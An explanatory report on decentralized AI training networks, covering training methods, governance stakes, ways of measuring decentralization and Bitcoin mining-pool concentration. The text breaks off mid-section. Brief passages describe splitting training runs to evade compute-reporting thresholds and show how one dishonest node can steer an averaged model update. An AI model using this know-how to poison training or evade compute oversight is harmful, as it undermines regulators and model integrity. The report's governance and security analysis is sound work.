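# Do decentralized compute networks for AI stay decentralized in practice?

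## What decentralized AI compute networks are and why their concentration matters

A decentralized AI compute network uses computers owned by many separate people and companies to train or run AI models over the internet. Startups have built most of these networks since about the start of 2024. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) estimates that these startups had raised around $145 million in venture capital by mid-2025.

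The founders promise a model that no single party controls, similar to the promise Bitcoin's supporters made about money. If many strangers each supply some of the computing power, no company can withhold the result, and no government can stop the training by closing one building.

A compute network is easiest to keep decentralized when it launches. As it grows, large providers may be cheaper than small ones, token holders may delegate their votes to a few professionals, and the company that wrote the software may keep deciding who can join. All of this can happen without anyone breaking a rule. The question is whether control stays spread out once a network has a lot of hardware and money in it.

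### How one model trains on many machines

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To train it, a computer takes a batch of text and works out which direction to move each parameter so that the model predicts that text better. Together, these directions make up the gradient. The computer then moves all the parameters slightly and starts again with the next batch. A large training run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times.

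The simplest way to split the work is by data, which engineers call data parallelism. Every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The sites then exchange gradients, average them and apply the same update to every copy. Without this exchange, the sites would end up with separate models, each trained on a fraction of the text. The research organization Epoch AI estimates in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that a giant run across 23 sites would need private fibre carrying 6 petabits per second to complete each exchange in under a quarter of a second.

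Household internet is far too slow to exchange every training update for a large AI model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a single update for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days to exchange at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The model needed about 235,000 updates, so exchanging them all would take about 5,000 years.

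The way round this is to exchange updates rarely and to shrink them first. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each node (one machine or cluster that joins as a single participant) trains its own copy of the model for many "inner" steps without contacting the others. If all nodes start from the parameters θ, and node r has reached θᵣ after its inner steps, it sends only the difference, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. The nodes average these differences and take one "outer" step. In its simplest form, this step is θ ← θ − α · mean(Δᵣ), where α sets the step size. All nodes then start again from the new θ. Although this is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, Douillard and colleagues could run up to 500 inner steps between exchanges, cutting traffic by up to a factor of 500, with only a small loss of quality (the loss grows with the number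 of nodes).

Compression shrinks the data that nodes still have to send. The startup Covenant AI used it to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over ordinary internet links. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each node sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values and saves the rest for later rounds. Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to mark its position, so the node sends 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The nodes also exchanged data only every 30 steps, which brought the total reduction in traffic to a factor of more than 4,000. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds communicating.

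Data parallelism requires each node to hold the whole model, which limits who can take part. Covenant AI expected every node to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, a recent type of GPU (the processor that does most AI training). Eight of them rent for about $50 an hour. Cruz, whose team at the company Macrocosmos has a rival method to promote, writes in *Orion-100B* that at that price "almost no one can join". The team's method cuts the model into slices, so that each node holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. A node can then be one older GPU at $1.25 an hour. This creates heavy traffic within every training step, which the team reduced from about 141 megabytes per transfer to 2.2. The startup Pluralis has trained a much smaller model, with 7.5 billion parameters, on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs. The choice of algorithm therefore partly determines who can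 be a provider.

### Distributed, decentralized, permissionless

A company can also use these techniques to link its own data centres, which has made the terminology confusing. Kryś and colleagues proposed using *distributed* for training one model across several sites, which may all belong to one company, and *decentralized* for training on computers owned by many independent parties. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google DeepMind (2026) has built a variant of DiLoCo that uses idle processors wherever they are. Both are distributed training. So is Epoch AI's 23-site plan, although its title includes the word "decentralized". A headline about decentralized training may well describe work by one of the largest companies in the industry.

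Kryś and colleagues set a stricter test for decentralized training, requiring that no central entity coordinate the run. In 2025, they found no training protocol that fully passed it. Some central control tends to remain, either because all updates pass through one server or because an organization assigns the work, monitors the nodes and manages the resources. In either case, one party can control the training even when thousands of people own the machines.

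Projects also differ in who can join. For INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model from the startup Prime Intellect, and for Consilience, from Nous Research, the operators approved each participant. Covenant-72B was permissionless, so anyone who met the published technical requirements could join without approval of their identity. Because participants may be strangers, the software has to check their work. In Covenant AI's system, a validator measures how much each node's update improves the model on small samples of text. It also compares the improvement on the text assigned to that node with the improvement on other text. A node whose update helps more on the other text probably copied someone else's work, and gets a negative score. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had them accepted.

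So even in a permissionless run, whoever sets the scoring rules has some control over who can take part, and participants need suitable hardware. Claims of openness also don't always apply to a particular run. Orion-100B, the 2026 run that Cruz reports, was closer to distributed training than to decentralized training, because Macrocosmos rented its 48 GPUs from several suppliers in five American data centres and still lists letting in untrusted outsiders as future work.

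### Three kinds of network

In a *collective training run*, participants pool their computers to train one model. Control depends on who supplied the compute, who chose the data and code, and who could stop the run. BigScience's *Petals* is related, but its volunteers work with an existing model, such as Llama 3.1, rather than training a new one from scratch. Each volunteer loads part of the model, and together they run or fine-tune it.

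A *token network* pays for AI work with its own cryptocurrency. Some participants train models, answer queries or do other tasks, and others score the results. The software then creates new tokens and pays them out according to the scores. Bittensor is the best-known example. The people who hold the tokens or do the scoring decide which machines earn anything, so counting machines is not enough to tell how decentralized the network is.

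In a *GPU rental marketplace*, such as Akash, owners list their hardware and customers rent it to run their own jobs, so there is no shared model. The marketplace matches owners with customers and handles payment, sometimes in tokens. Control depends on who writes the listing rules and who owns the hardware that customers actually rent. Those owners can be far fewer than the owners who list hardware.

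The three overlap. Covenant-72B was a collective training run inside Bittensor, and participants could have rented the required GPUs from a cloud company. Counting nodes, token holders or hardware owners can therefore give three different answers about how decentralized the same run was.

### Mining, pools, staking and delegation

Blockchains (shared ledgers that many computers keep in step) met the same problem earlier, and they keep public records.

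Bitcoin relies on participants called miners, rather than a central bookkeeper, to maintain its ledger. Roughly every ten minutes, one miner adds a block of transactions and collects a reward in bitcoin. To add a block, a miner must be the first to find a number that, when combined with the block and put through a fixed mathematical function, gives a result below a set target. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so a miner's chance of winning equals its share of the network's total guessing power, called the hashrate. A party with more than half of the hashrate could add blocks faster than everyone else combined, which would let it undo recent transactions and exclude any it chose.

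A miner with one millionth of Bitcoin's hashrate would wait about 19 years, on average, to find a block. To get a steadier income, miners join mining pools. The pool operator gives members easier versions of the puzzle to measure how much work each one does, then divides the rewards accordingly after taking a fee. The operator usually also chooses which transactions go into the block, and so can influence a large share of Bitcoin's blocks without owning any mining machines. However, members can switch to another pool within minutes.

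Proof-of-stake blockchains, the largest of which is Ethereum, use deposits instead of the guessing. Participants called validators lock up tokens as their stake, and the software selects validators to propose and vote on new blocks in proportion to how much each has locked up. Validators who cheat can lose part of their deposit. In many of these systems, a party with more than a third of the stake can prevent the others from finalizing blocks.

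Running a validator requires keeping a machine online at all times, which most token holders don't want to do. Many chains let them delegate their stake to a professional validator, who casts the votes and keeps a commission from the rewards. The holders still own the tokens, but the votes become concentrated among validators who may own very few tokens themselves, much as block production becomes concentrated among pool operators who own no machines.

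### How large the networks are

Researchers measure training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text (here, a token is a fragment of a word, not a cryptocurrency). In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the day, such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. If both rates held, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

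The runs of 2026 do not clearly keep to that schedule. In March, Covenant AI presented Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind. With 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, it used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still within Epoch AI's range from the year before. That is eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, whose technical report appeared some 15 months earlier, so compute grew a little over fivefold a year, roughly the pace of the frontier. This estimate rests on only two runs, and one big run would change it. But the 20-fold figure relies on years when the projects were tiny, and extending it to 2030 would be rash. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days to save money.

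Frontier training compute was still growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. The largest run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Many of the best models need less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a December statement by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that most of the Claude models released this year took under 10²⁶ FLOP each, some far less. Outside the large companies, the open project Marin trains its largest model on donated GPUs. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports 23 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) and 18 trillion tokens.

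| Training run | Who controlled the computers | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B (2026) | One operator, renting from several suppliers | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 1/720 |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Approved participants | 6 × 10²² | 1/8 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Permissionless participants | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Marin 535B (2026, as planned) | One project, with a donor's gift | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
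| Most Claude models of 2026 | One company | under 10²⁶ | under 210 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | One company | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,050 |

The compute gap is therefore about a thousandfold against the largest known run, and 200-fold or less against many of this year's leading models. Small decentralized networks cannot simply copy the leading companies' efficiency, since it comes partly from methods those companies keep secret. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

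The gap in hardware is larger. Covenant AI accepted updates from at most 20 nodes per round, each with eight B200 GPUs, for a total of 160. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip. Even if one B200 counts as three H100s, Colossus 2 has more than 3,000 times the capacity. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the ratio at 300 to one, based on an estimated 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for Covenant AI's network. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply about a tenth of that speed, so Epoch AI's ratio probably understated the gap.

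Epoch AI used two precedents to estimate how far such networks could grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation is a very different workload, so this figure shows only a rough magnitude. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth around $30 billion, which would pay for a gigawatt AI site and a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. On that basis, Epoch AI estimated that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but still thought it unlikely that they would reach the frontier this decade.

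Bitcoin, which pays its participants, reached a peak scale more than a hundred times that of Folding@home, which relied on volunteers. If decentralized AI networks must also pay participants to reach frontier scale, the money will presumably attract professional providers who buy hardware in bulk. Bitcoin makes large decentralized networks look possible, but its miners have grouped into pools.

### What hangs on the answer for governance

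Many proposals for governing advanced AI rely on the fact that training takes a lot of hardware, which is concentrated in a few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. A data centre that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide, and governments can give its owner orders.

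Spreading AI hardware over the internet makes oversight harder. Inspectors have no large site to look for, and in a true peer-to-peer network, where the nodes coordinate among themselves and replace any that fail, there is nobody to serve with a shutdown order. Kryś and colleagues argue that this weakens oversight more than publishing a model's weights does, because anyone who wants to run a published model at scale still needs a cluster that somebody can find. They also worry about "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one run across several cloud companies so that each piece stays below a legal reporting threshold. This is much more practical when the pieces rarely need to exchange data. The INTELLECT-1 nodes synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to avoid detection could lengthen the interval.

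How much this matters depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes "systemic risk" in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times what Covenant-72B used. That margin shrinks if the compute requirement falls. After McCandlish's statement, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called the low figures "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models but not necessarily the strongest, and guessed that one of those took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov also guessed that newer methods could achieve the same ability with 10²⁶. Even then, a decentralized network would need those methods and about 200 times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

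Other proposals replace compute with a different measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories each commit to limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and stay within them until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. A company can make such a commitment, but it is hard to see who would make it for a network without an operator.

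Decentralizing AI compute is meant to keep a few companies from holding too much power. If they own all the capable models, everyone else depends on their prices, their judgement and their continued willingness to serve. Kryś and colleagues take seriously the argument that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and whole countries from this dependence. They add that organizations such as hospitals or carmakers could help train a model on their private data without handing it over. In principle, there is hardware available for such networks. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though it also expected that their share might rise considerably.

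Marin gets an open model without a decentralized network, on five times the compute of Covenant-72B, but it depends on a donor. A decentralized network could add a model that continues to exist even if a donor, company or government would prefer that it didn't, which also worries people who want an off-switch. Kryś and colleagues take neither side. They suggest asking how much risk a network adds to what already exists, and think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in the meantime.

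If a network consolidates until four hosting companies supply most of its compute, a regulator can write to those four companies, and the network becomes about as easy to govern as the ordinary cloud. It also becomes only about as much of a check on concentrated power as the cloud is. Easier governance may reassure people who mainly fear uncontrolled AI, but those more worried about a handful of dominant firms no longer have a reason to support the network.

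It is worse when a few parties control a network and nobody can tell who they are. In a permissionless network, one owner can register many accounts that look independent (Sybil identities), from any country. The public then has no check on that owner's power, and regulators don't know whom to contact. In the opposite case, a network has thousands of separate owners, but one well-known company's servers determine which updates count, so a single court order could end the training run.

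## How to measure whether a network is decentralized

Counting participants is useful only once it is clear what they control. *Quantifying Decentralization* (Srinivasan and Lee, 2017) proposes a procedure for blockchains that also works for AI networks if the thresholds are changed. An auditor lists the layers of the network that someone could control, decides how large a share of each layer would give control, and groups accounts by owner before applying any formulas. The layer that takes the fewest parties to control determines the result for the whole network.

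### Where control can sit

In an AI compute network, six layers cover most of the possibilities:

- hardware: who owns the GPUs
- hosting: whose data centres and internet connections the GPUs use
- software: who writes the program that the nodes run
- coordination: who admits nodes, hands out work and accepts or rejects updates
- tokens: who holds the coins that carry votes or pay participants
- rule changes: who can alter the scoring, rewards or entry requirements after launch

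*The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a longer list, with eight layers for blockchains, including geography, and notes that a system can be well spread in one layer and concentrated in another. Srinivasan and Lee found that it took 456 addresses to reach a majority in Bitcoin's ownership layer but only five parties in mining. One program, Bitcoin Core, ran on most of the nodes, so Bitcoin scored 1 by their rule.

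In *Decentralized Systems Aren't*, the engineer and blogger dshr (2024) reprints those figures and argues that a system is only as decentralized as its least decentralized layer. One example is LOCKSS, a network dshr helped start, in which libraries keep copies of the journals they subscribe to and repair each other's damaged files. Storage stayed spread across the libraries, but Stanford did nearly all the programming, every library ended up running the same software, and the project later required permission to join so that users would pay.

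People disagree about whether shared software gives anyone control. The Bitcoin writer Harding, in *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*, argues that several competing programs would weaken Bitcoin, because reviewers would have more code to check and a small mismatch between the programs could split the network. Users can also refuse an update. *Bitcoin Core versions run by mining pools* (2025) infers from the blocks each pool produces that Foundry, the largest pool, took about seven months to install version 28 and 13 months to install version 29. Developers who have to wait a year for their biggest user to install an update do not have the power that a score of 1 implies. A bug in the shared program would still affect everyone who runs it.

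When a network's score is the minimum across its layers, the choice of layers can determine the result. Srinivasan and Lee point out that Ethereum would score 1 if its founder counted as a layer, and that Bitcoin would have scored 1 if miners were grouped by country, since most mining was then in China. An auditor who reports only the minimum should at least list the layers measured.

### What share gives control

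Srinivasan and Lee used 51 per cent as the default threshold and allowed a different figure for each layer. For Bitcoin mining, a majority is the natural choice. Proof-of-stake systems usually have two thresholds. In *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus*, Motepalli and Jacobsen (2025) count how many validators it takes to reach one third of the stake, which is enough to stop new blocks, and how many it takes to reach two thirds, which is enough to approve blocks without anyone else. Blocking a decision usually takes a smaller share than forcing one through, so it helps to measure both.

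Damage can begin well below the 51 per cent threshold. Harding's main objection to that figure is that a minority willing to lose money can also rewrite recent transactions. According to *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, by the pseudonymous developer b10c (2025), a pool with 40 per cent of the hashrate has roughly an even chance of outrunning all the others for six blocks, the depth at which recipients conventionally treat a payment as final. Smaller disruptions happen by luck. In March 2026, Foundry, with about 30 per cent of the hashrate, mined seven blocks in a row and won a race that knocked out one block from AntPool and one from ViaBTC (b10c, 2026, *two block reorg at height 941880*).

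### Who counts as one party

Most of the error comes from how the auditor groups accounts by owner. The security firm Trail of Bits listed up to 219,182 Ethereum validators in August 2021. *Are Blockchains Decentralized?* (Sultanik, Remie and colleagues, 2022) reports that four depositors, with 12 nodes between them, held more than a third of the stake. The coefficient for stopping the chain is 12 if each node counts as a party, or 4 if each depositor does. On Binance's BSC chain, seven validators held a third of the stake, but Binance controlled three of them, so the paper counts those three as one party and records a coefficient of 5.

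Nobody can do this grouping from the ledger alone. Harding observes that miners, developers and exchanges all describe themselves, and can use false names or several names. A count of unverified accounts therefore gives only an upper limit on decentralization. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (Ju, Valavi and colleagues, 2025) treats each address that received block rewards as a separate party, and correctly concludes that true decentralization can only be equal to or lower than its figures.

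Some layers also need a unit other than the owner. *GPoS* (2025) compares a blockchain with a coefficient of 20 and validators around the world to one with a coefficient of 100 and all its validators in one data centre. The usual calculation ranks the second blockchain higher. To detect this concentration, the auditor has to count again at the hosting layer, treating each data centre or hosting company as one party.

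### The measures and what they miss

Suppose n parties hold shares p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of some layer, ordered from largest to smallest and adding up to 1.

The **Nakamoto coefficient** at threshold T is the smallest k for which p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ > T. It is the only common measure with a direct practical meaning, since it gives the number of parties that would have to collude, or that an attacker or a court would have to reach. It doesn't measure how the shares are split inside or outside the controlling group. At T = ½, a network of four equal parties scores 3, and so does a network in which one party has 49 per cent and 51 others have 1 per cent each, although the largest party in the second network is almost in control already. Ju and colleagues add that the coefficient makes sense only where a threshold exists, and many systems don't have one.

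The **top-k share** is the combined share of the k largest parties, p₁ + … + pₖ, for a fixed k such as 3. It is easy to follow over time. b10c, for example, tracks Bitcoin by adding up the shares of the largest two to six pools. But the measure doesn't show how the total is divided among those parties. The top-3 share is 60 per cent whether three parties have 20 per cent each or one has 58 per cent and two have 1 per cent each.

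The **HHI**, which competition authorities use, is 10,000 × (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²). Squaring gives large parties extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized parties that would produce the same score, so an HHI of 2,000 is equivalent to five equal parties. Motepalli and Jacobsen overstate when they say that the HHI ignores the number of validators, because with n parties it cannot fall below 10,000/n. A bigger problem is that the HHI has no threshold for control. A network where one party has 51 per cent and thousands of tiny ones share the rest has an HHI of about 2,600, close to the 2,500 of a network with four equal parties, even though a single party controls only the first.

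The **Gini coefficient** compares every party with every other: G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2n. It measures inequality among the parties the auditor includes and ignores how many there are. A single party that owns everything scores 0, the same as a thousand equal ones. In an example from Srinivasan and Lee, 1,000 exchanges have a Gini of 0.8 and ten miners have a Gini of 0.7, so the exchanges look more centralized, even though an attacker might need to control 57 exchanges but only three miners.

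The Gini also depends heavily on the cut-off for inclusion. If Srinivasan and Lee had included everyone on Earth, most of whom own no bitcoin, the ownership figure would have been above 0.99. They counted only addresses with at least 185 bitcoin, and called that cut-off imperfect. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* reports that studies of financial tokens often find values above 0.90. Such figures are hard to compare without knowing each study's cut-off.

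Ju and colleagues prefer **Shannon entropy**, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, because it rises when there are more parties or their shares are more even. It is 2 bits for four equal parties and 3 bits for eight. It suits long time series, but as with the HHI, you can't tell from it whether any party has crossed a threshold.

### A worked example: Bitcoin's pools in October 2026

Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* lists how many of 1,008 blocks, about a week's worth, each pool found. The snapshot ends at block 969,910, which dates it to early October 2026. Foundry found 268 blocks (26.59 per cent), AntPool 212 (21.03), F2Pool 165 (16.37), ViaBTC 99 (9.82) and SpiderPool 71 (7.04). The rest went to SecPool, MARA Pool, Luxor, OCEAN, BTC.com, Braiins, Binance Pool, WhitePool and an "Unknown" category.

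Foundry and AntPool together hold 47.62 per cent, just short of half. Adding F2Pool brings the total to 63.99 per cent, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 3. For the HHI, Foundry contributes 26.59² = 707 points, AntPool 442 and F2Pool 268. With the smaller pools, the total is 1,621.

Some of these pools may not be independent. In 2025, b10c listed smaller pools that developers suspect of relaying AntPool's work under their own names, and mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* has the same list. Five of them appear in the October table: SecPool, Luxor, BTC.com, Braiins and Binance Pool. The right-hand column below counts their 108 blocks as AntPool's. This grouping is an assumption, as both lists note, and a pool that relayed work in 2025 may have stopped since.

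| Measure | Pools as listed | Suspected relay pools counted with AntPool |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 14 | 9 |
| Largest party | Foundry, 26.6% | AntPool group, 31.7% |
| Top-3 share | 64.0% | 74.7% |
| Nakamoto coefficient at one half | 3 | 2 |
| HHI | 1,621 | 2,153 |
| Shannon entropy | 3.01 bits | 2.50 bits |
| Gini coefficient | 0.57 | 0.52 |

With the grouping, AntPool and Foundry have 58.3 per cent between them, and the coefficient falls to 2. The HHI rises by a third. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which covers mergers, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so the grouping alone decides which side of that line Bitcoin mining falls on. (The line is there to flag mergers that might reduce competition, and has nothing to do with attacks on a ledger.)

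After six pools merge into one, the Gini coefficient improves even though every other measure shows more concentration. This happens because the merger removes five small pools from the list, and the remaining parties are more alike in size. An operator could therefore improve the Gini by buying small competitors.

An earlier snapshot from Hashrate Index, covering 1,031 blocks up to mid-May, gives similar results. Foundry's share was larger, at 31.6 per cent, and AntPool's was smaller, at 15.3 per cent. The grouping again lowered the coefficient from 3 to 2 and raised the HHI from 1,634 to 2,065. The table listed "OCEAN" and "Ocean" separately, but they are almost certainly the same pool. Merging them makes little difference because the pool is tiny.

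Luck matters more, because finding a block is random. Over 1,008 blocks, the measured combined share of two large pools can easily be 3 percentage points above or below their true share. Foundry and AntPool's true share in October could therefore have been slightly above half, which would make the coefficient 2 even if every small pool were independent. With the grouping, the 58.3 per cent is too far above half to be due to luck.

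### What counts as control in a training run

AI training has no equivalent of Bitcoin's 51 per cent rule, which exists because Bitcoin's software always follows the chain with the most work behind it. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) makes the general point that a Nakamoto coefficient measures concentration within one specified architecture, so neither the number nor its threshold applies to a system built differently. For a training run, the auditor has to work out the threshold from how the run combines updates.

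In the simplest method, the nodes average their updates. If there are n nodes and the other nodes' updates add up to S, a node that wants the average to equal some target t can send n·t − S, which makes the average exactly t. The threshold for steering the whole model is therefore one dishonest node, however many honest ones there are, provided that the dishonest node can see or guess what the others sent and nothing limits the size of its update.

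The number of nodes needed to control the result depends on how the software combines their values. If it takes the median of each value instead of the average, a dishonest party needs more than half of the nodes to set the result freely. With fewer, it can only shift each value within the range that honest nodes sent. If the software keeps the average but caps the size of each update, influence grows in proportion to the number of nodes, with no jump at 51 per cent, so a party with 30 per cent of the nodes has at most 30 per cent of the influence.

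Many networks combine only some of the updates they receive. In Covenant-72B, the power to steer the model lay largely with whoever set and computed the scores used to select updates. If 20 strangers had supplied equal amounts of compute, the hardware layer would have had an HHI of 500 and a coefficient of 11, which both indicate strong decentralization. But the coefficient at the coordination layer would still have been 1 if one party's scores decided which updates counted.

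Admission is simpler to measure. dshr argues that a network that requires permission is centralized around whoever grants it. That is right about admission, though it may be too harsh a judgment of an entire project. In INTELLECT-1, the coefficient for admission was 1, no matter how many organizations lent machines.

Whether one party can stop a training run depends on how the run divides the model among nodes. When every node has a full copy, losing a provider only slows the run. If half of the compute leaves, the remaining work takes about twice as long. When each node has only a slice, as in Orion-100B, the run needs at least one working copy of every slice. A party with a small share of the hardware could halt training if it had the only copies of one slice. The relevant measure is therefore the smallest number of separate owners for any slice.

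For the finished weights (the model's parameters), it helps to count both how many holders it takes to release them and how many it takes to withhold them. Anyone with a complete set can publish it, so keeping the model from the public requires every holder to agree. More copies make a model harder to suppress and harder to contain, so whether they are an improvement depends on whether the reader worries more about suppression or leaks.

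| Power | What it takes | Whom to count |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the model with bad updates | One node under plain averaging, more than half under a median | Owners of nodes whose updates get through |
| Choose which updates count | Control of enough of the scoring | Parties that run validators or set the scoring rules |
| Admit or exclude nodes | Control of the entry list or software | Operators |
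| Halt the run | Control of any part with no substitute | Owners of the scarcest slice, the server or the source of payment |
| Publish the weights | One complete copy | Holders, including groups whose slices make up a full model |
| Withhold the weights | Every complete copy | The same holders |

Public records rarely contain enough information to fill in every row. A project may list its nodes without naming their owners, or not disclose who has the keys to its server. It is better to leave a row blank than to guess. If the row for the coordination layer is blank, a good hardware figure is not enough to call the network decentralized.

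### The objection that parties can be replaced

If Foundry began to exclude certain transactions, its members could quickly switch pools, and Foundry would lose its 27 per cent share. A company that owned 27 per cent of the machines outright would keep its share. The coefficient would be 3 in both cases, so critics can fairly say that it overstates the danger when the share belongs to a pool.

But members have to notice the problem and have a better pool to move to. Protos' *Troubling new Bitcoin research into Bitmain mining proxies* reports that many miners rarely or never leave pools that pass on draft blocks from Bitmain, the hardware maker that owns AntPool. If the suspected grouping is correct, a miner who left AntPool for Braiins would still be working on AntPool's blocks. Members would also have to leave quickly, because six blocks take only about an hour.

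One way to test the objection is to remove the leading parties and count again. Ju and colleagues run simulations of this kind. In the grouped October figures, removing AntPool's group and Foundry leaves 420 blocks. F2Pool and ViaBTC found 264 of them, or 63 per cent, so the coefficient is still 2. If miners left the two leaders for the other pools in proportion to size, F2Pool and ViaBTC would together hold a majority. The coefficient would rise only if miners deliberately moved to small pools.

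The objection is still right that a coefficient alone leaves out how long a participant would take to replace, so an estimate of that time should appear next to it. In a training run, a GPU provider is usually easy to replace because another node can join in a later round. Replacing the operator is harder because it requires the latest weights, the code, a record of which text the model has already seen, and a way to pay people. If the code is public and every node keeps a full copy of the model, the participants could have a new coordinator running within days, so a coefficient of 1 at that layer is mostly a nuisance. It is much more serious when the operator has the only complete copy or pays everyone in a token it controls.

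## What a decade of Bitcoin mining pools shows

In 2014 Bitcoin's biggest mining pool, GHash.io, grew too large. The pool, which belonged to the trading site CEX.IO, reached 42 per cent of the hashrate in January and, as CoinDesk (2014) reported, temporarily stopped accepting new independent miners. By mid-June it had passed 51 per cent anyway. Finance Magnates' *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit* describes panic among Bitcoin users and a price drop of as much as 11 per cent in 12 hours. In July GHash.io pledged to stay below 40 per cent, and by the 17th its share was 33 per cent.

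A pledge like this is weak evidence by itself. SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014) points out that the pool had already promised to stay under 40 per cent and broke that promise in June. The fall to 33 per cent is better evidence because it took only about a month, although the figures don't separate miners who left in alarm from machines that CEX.IO moved or turned away. GHash.io closed in 2016.

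People were already arguing about how dangerous a majority pool is. Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014), a blog post from the university's technology policy centre, gives two reasons not to worry. Cheating would destroy the value of the coins GHash.io was earning, at a time when each block paid about $15,000, and the miners in the pool could leave. The post accepts that theft was unlikely but doubts that miners would always leave a dishonest pool, because it could use some of its gains to pay them to stay. Even an honest majority pool could use its power as a threat in any dispute over Bitcoin's rules.

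Readers corrected the post by pointing out that even a majority pool can't create extra coins, because every node checks every block. One of them, Gordon Mohr, added that a party with that much mining power could easily hide it by running several pools under different names.

### The shares since 2016

Researchers can count pools because pools usually label their blocks. Each block includes a "coinbase" transaction that pays out the reward, and most pools write a short tag into it, such as "/F2Pool/". b10c matches these tags, and the payment addresses that pools reuse, against a public list. b10c then divides each pool's blocks by the day's total to get its share, and averages that share over 31 days. The method relies on pools labelling their blocks honestly, which Bitcoin's rules don't require.

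The table combines b10c's history with a one-month snapshot from D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* and a one-week snapshot from Hashrate Index, both from 2026. In the two right-hand columns, AntPool includes the pools that b10c suspects of relaying AntPool's work.

| Period | Largest two, by tag | Largest six, by tag | Largest two, relays grouped | Largest six, relays grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
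| May 2017 | under 30% | under 65% | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2019 to 2022 | about 35% | about 75% | no estimate | no estimate |
| December 2023 | over 55% | 90% | 60–70%* | 96–99%* |
| Month to mid-June 2026 | 46.1% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 93.7% |
| Week to early October 2026 | 47.6% | 85.0% | 58.3% | 95.3% |

*Range for the two years to April 2025.

Mining was much more concentrated in 2023 than in 2017, and concentration has fallen only slightly since. The two largest pools together still sometimes account for more than half of Bitcoin's mining power. Gill (2026), in *Two Players Quietly Took Over Bitcoin's Mining Power*, put Foundry and AntPool at a combined 51.6 per cent in March.

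Mining was also more concentrated at the 2017 low point than it looks. *Measurement and Analysis of the Bitcoin Networks* (2019) finds that the top five pools mined more than half of the blocks every day from February 2016 to January 2019. Some of the pools also had a common backer, though a count by tag treats them as separate. The hardware maker Bitmain owned AntPool and BTC.com at the time and had helped to start ViaBTC.

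By around May 2018, BTC.com, F2Pool and AntPool had almost half of the hashrate, according to *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024). From March 2019, those three and Poolin had more than half. New pools such as Lubian.com and Binance Pool slightly reduced their share at the end of 2020. So about three to five pools controlled a majority of the hashrate for most of the decade, even in the years now considered decentralized.

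### Small pools that pass on AntPool's work

A pool sends its members "jobs", which are draft blocks that still lack a winning number. Anyone can connect to a pool and record its jobs. Developers who did this noticed that AntPool and several smaller pools were sending very similar jobs.

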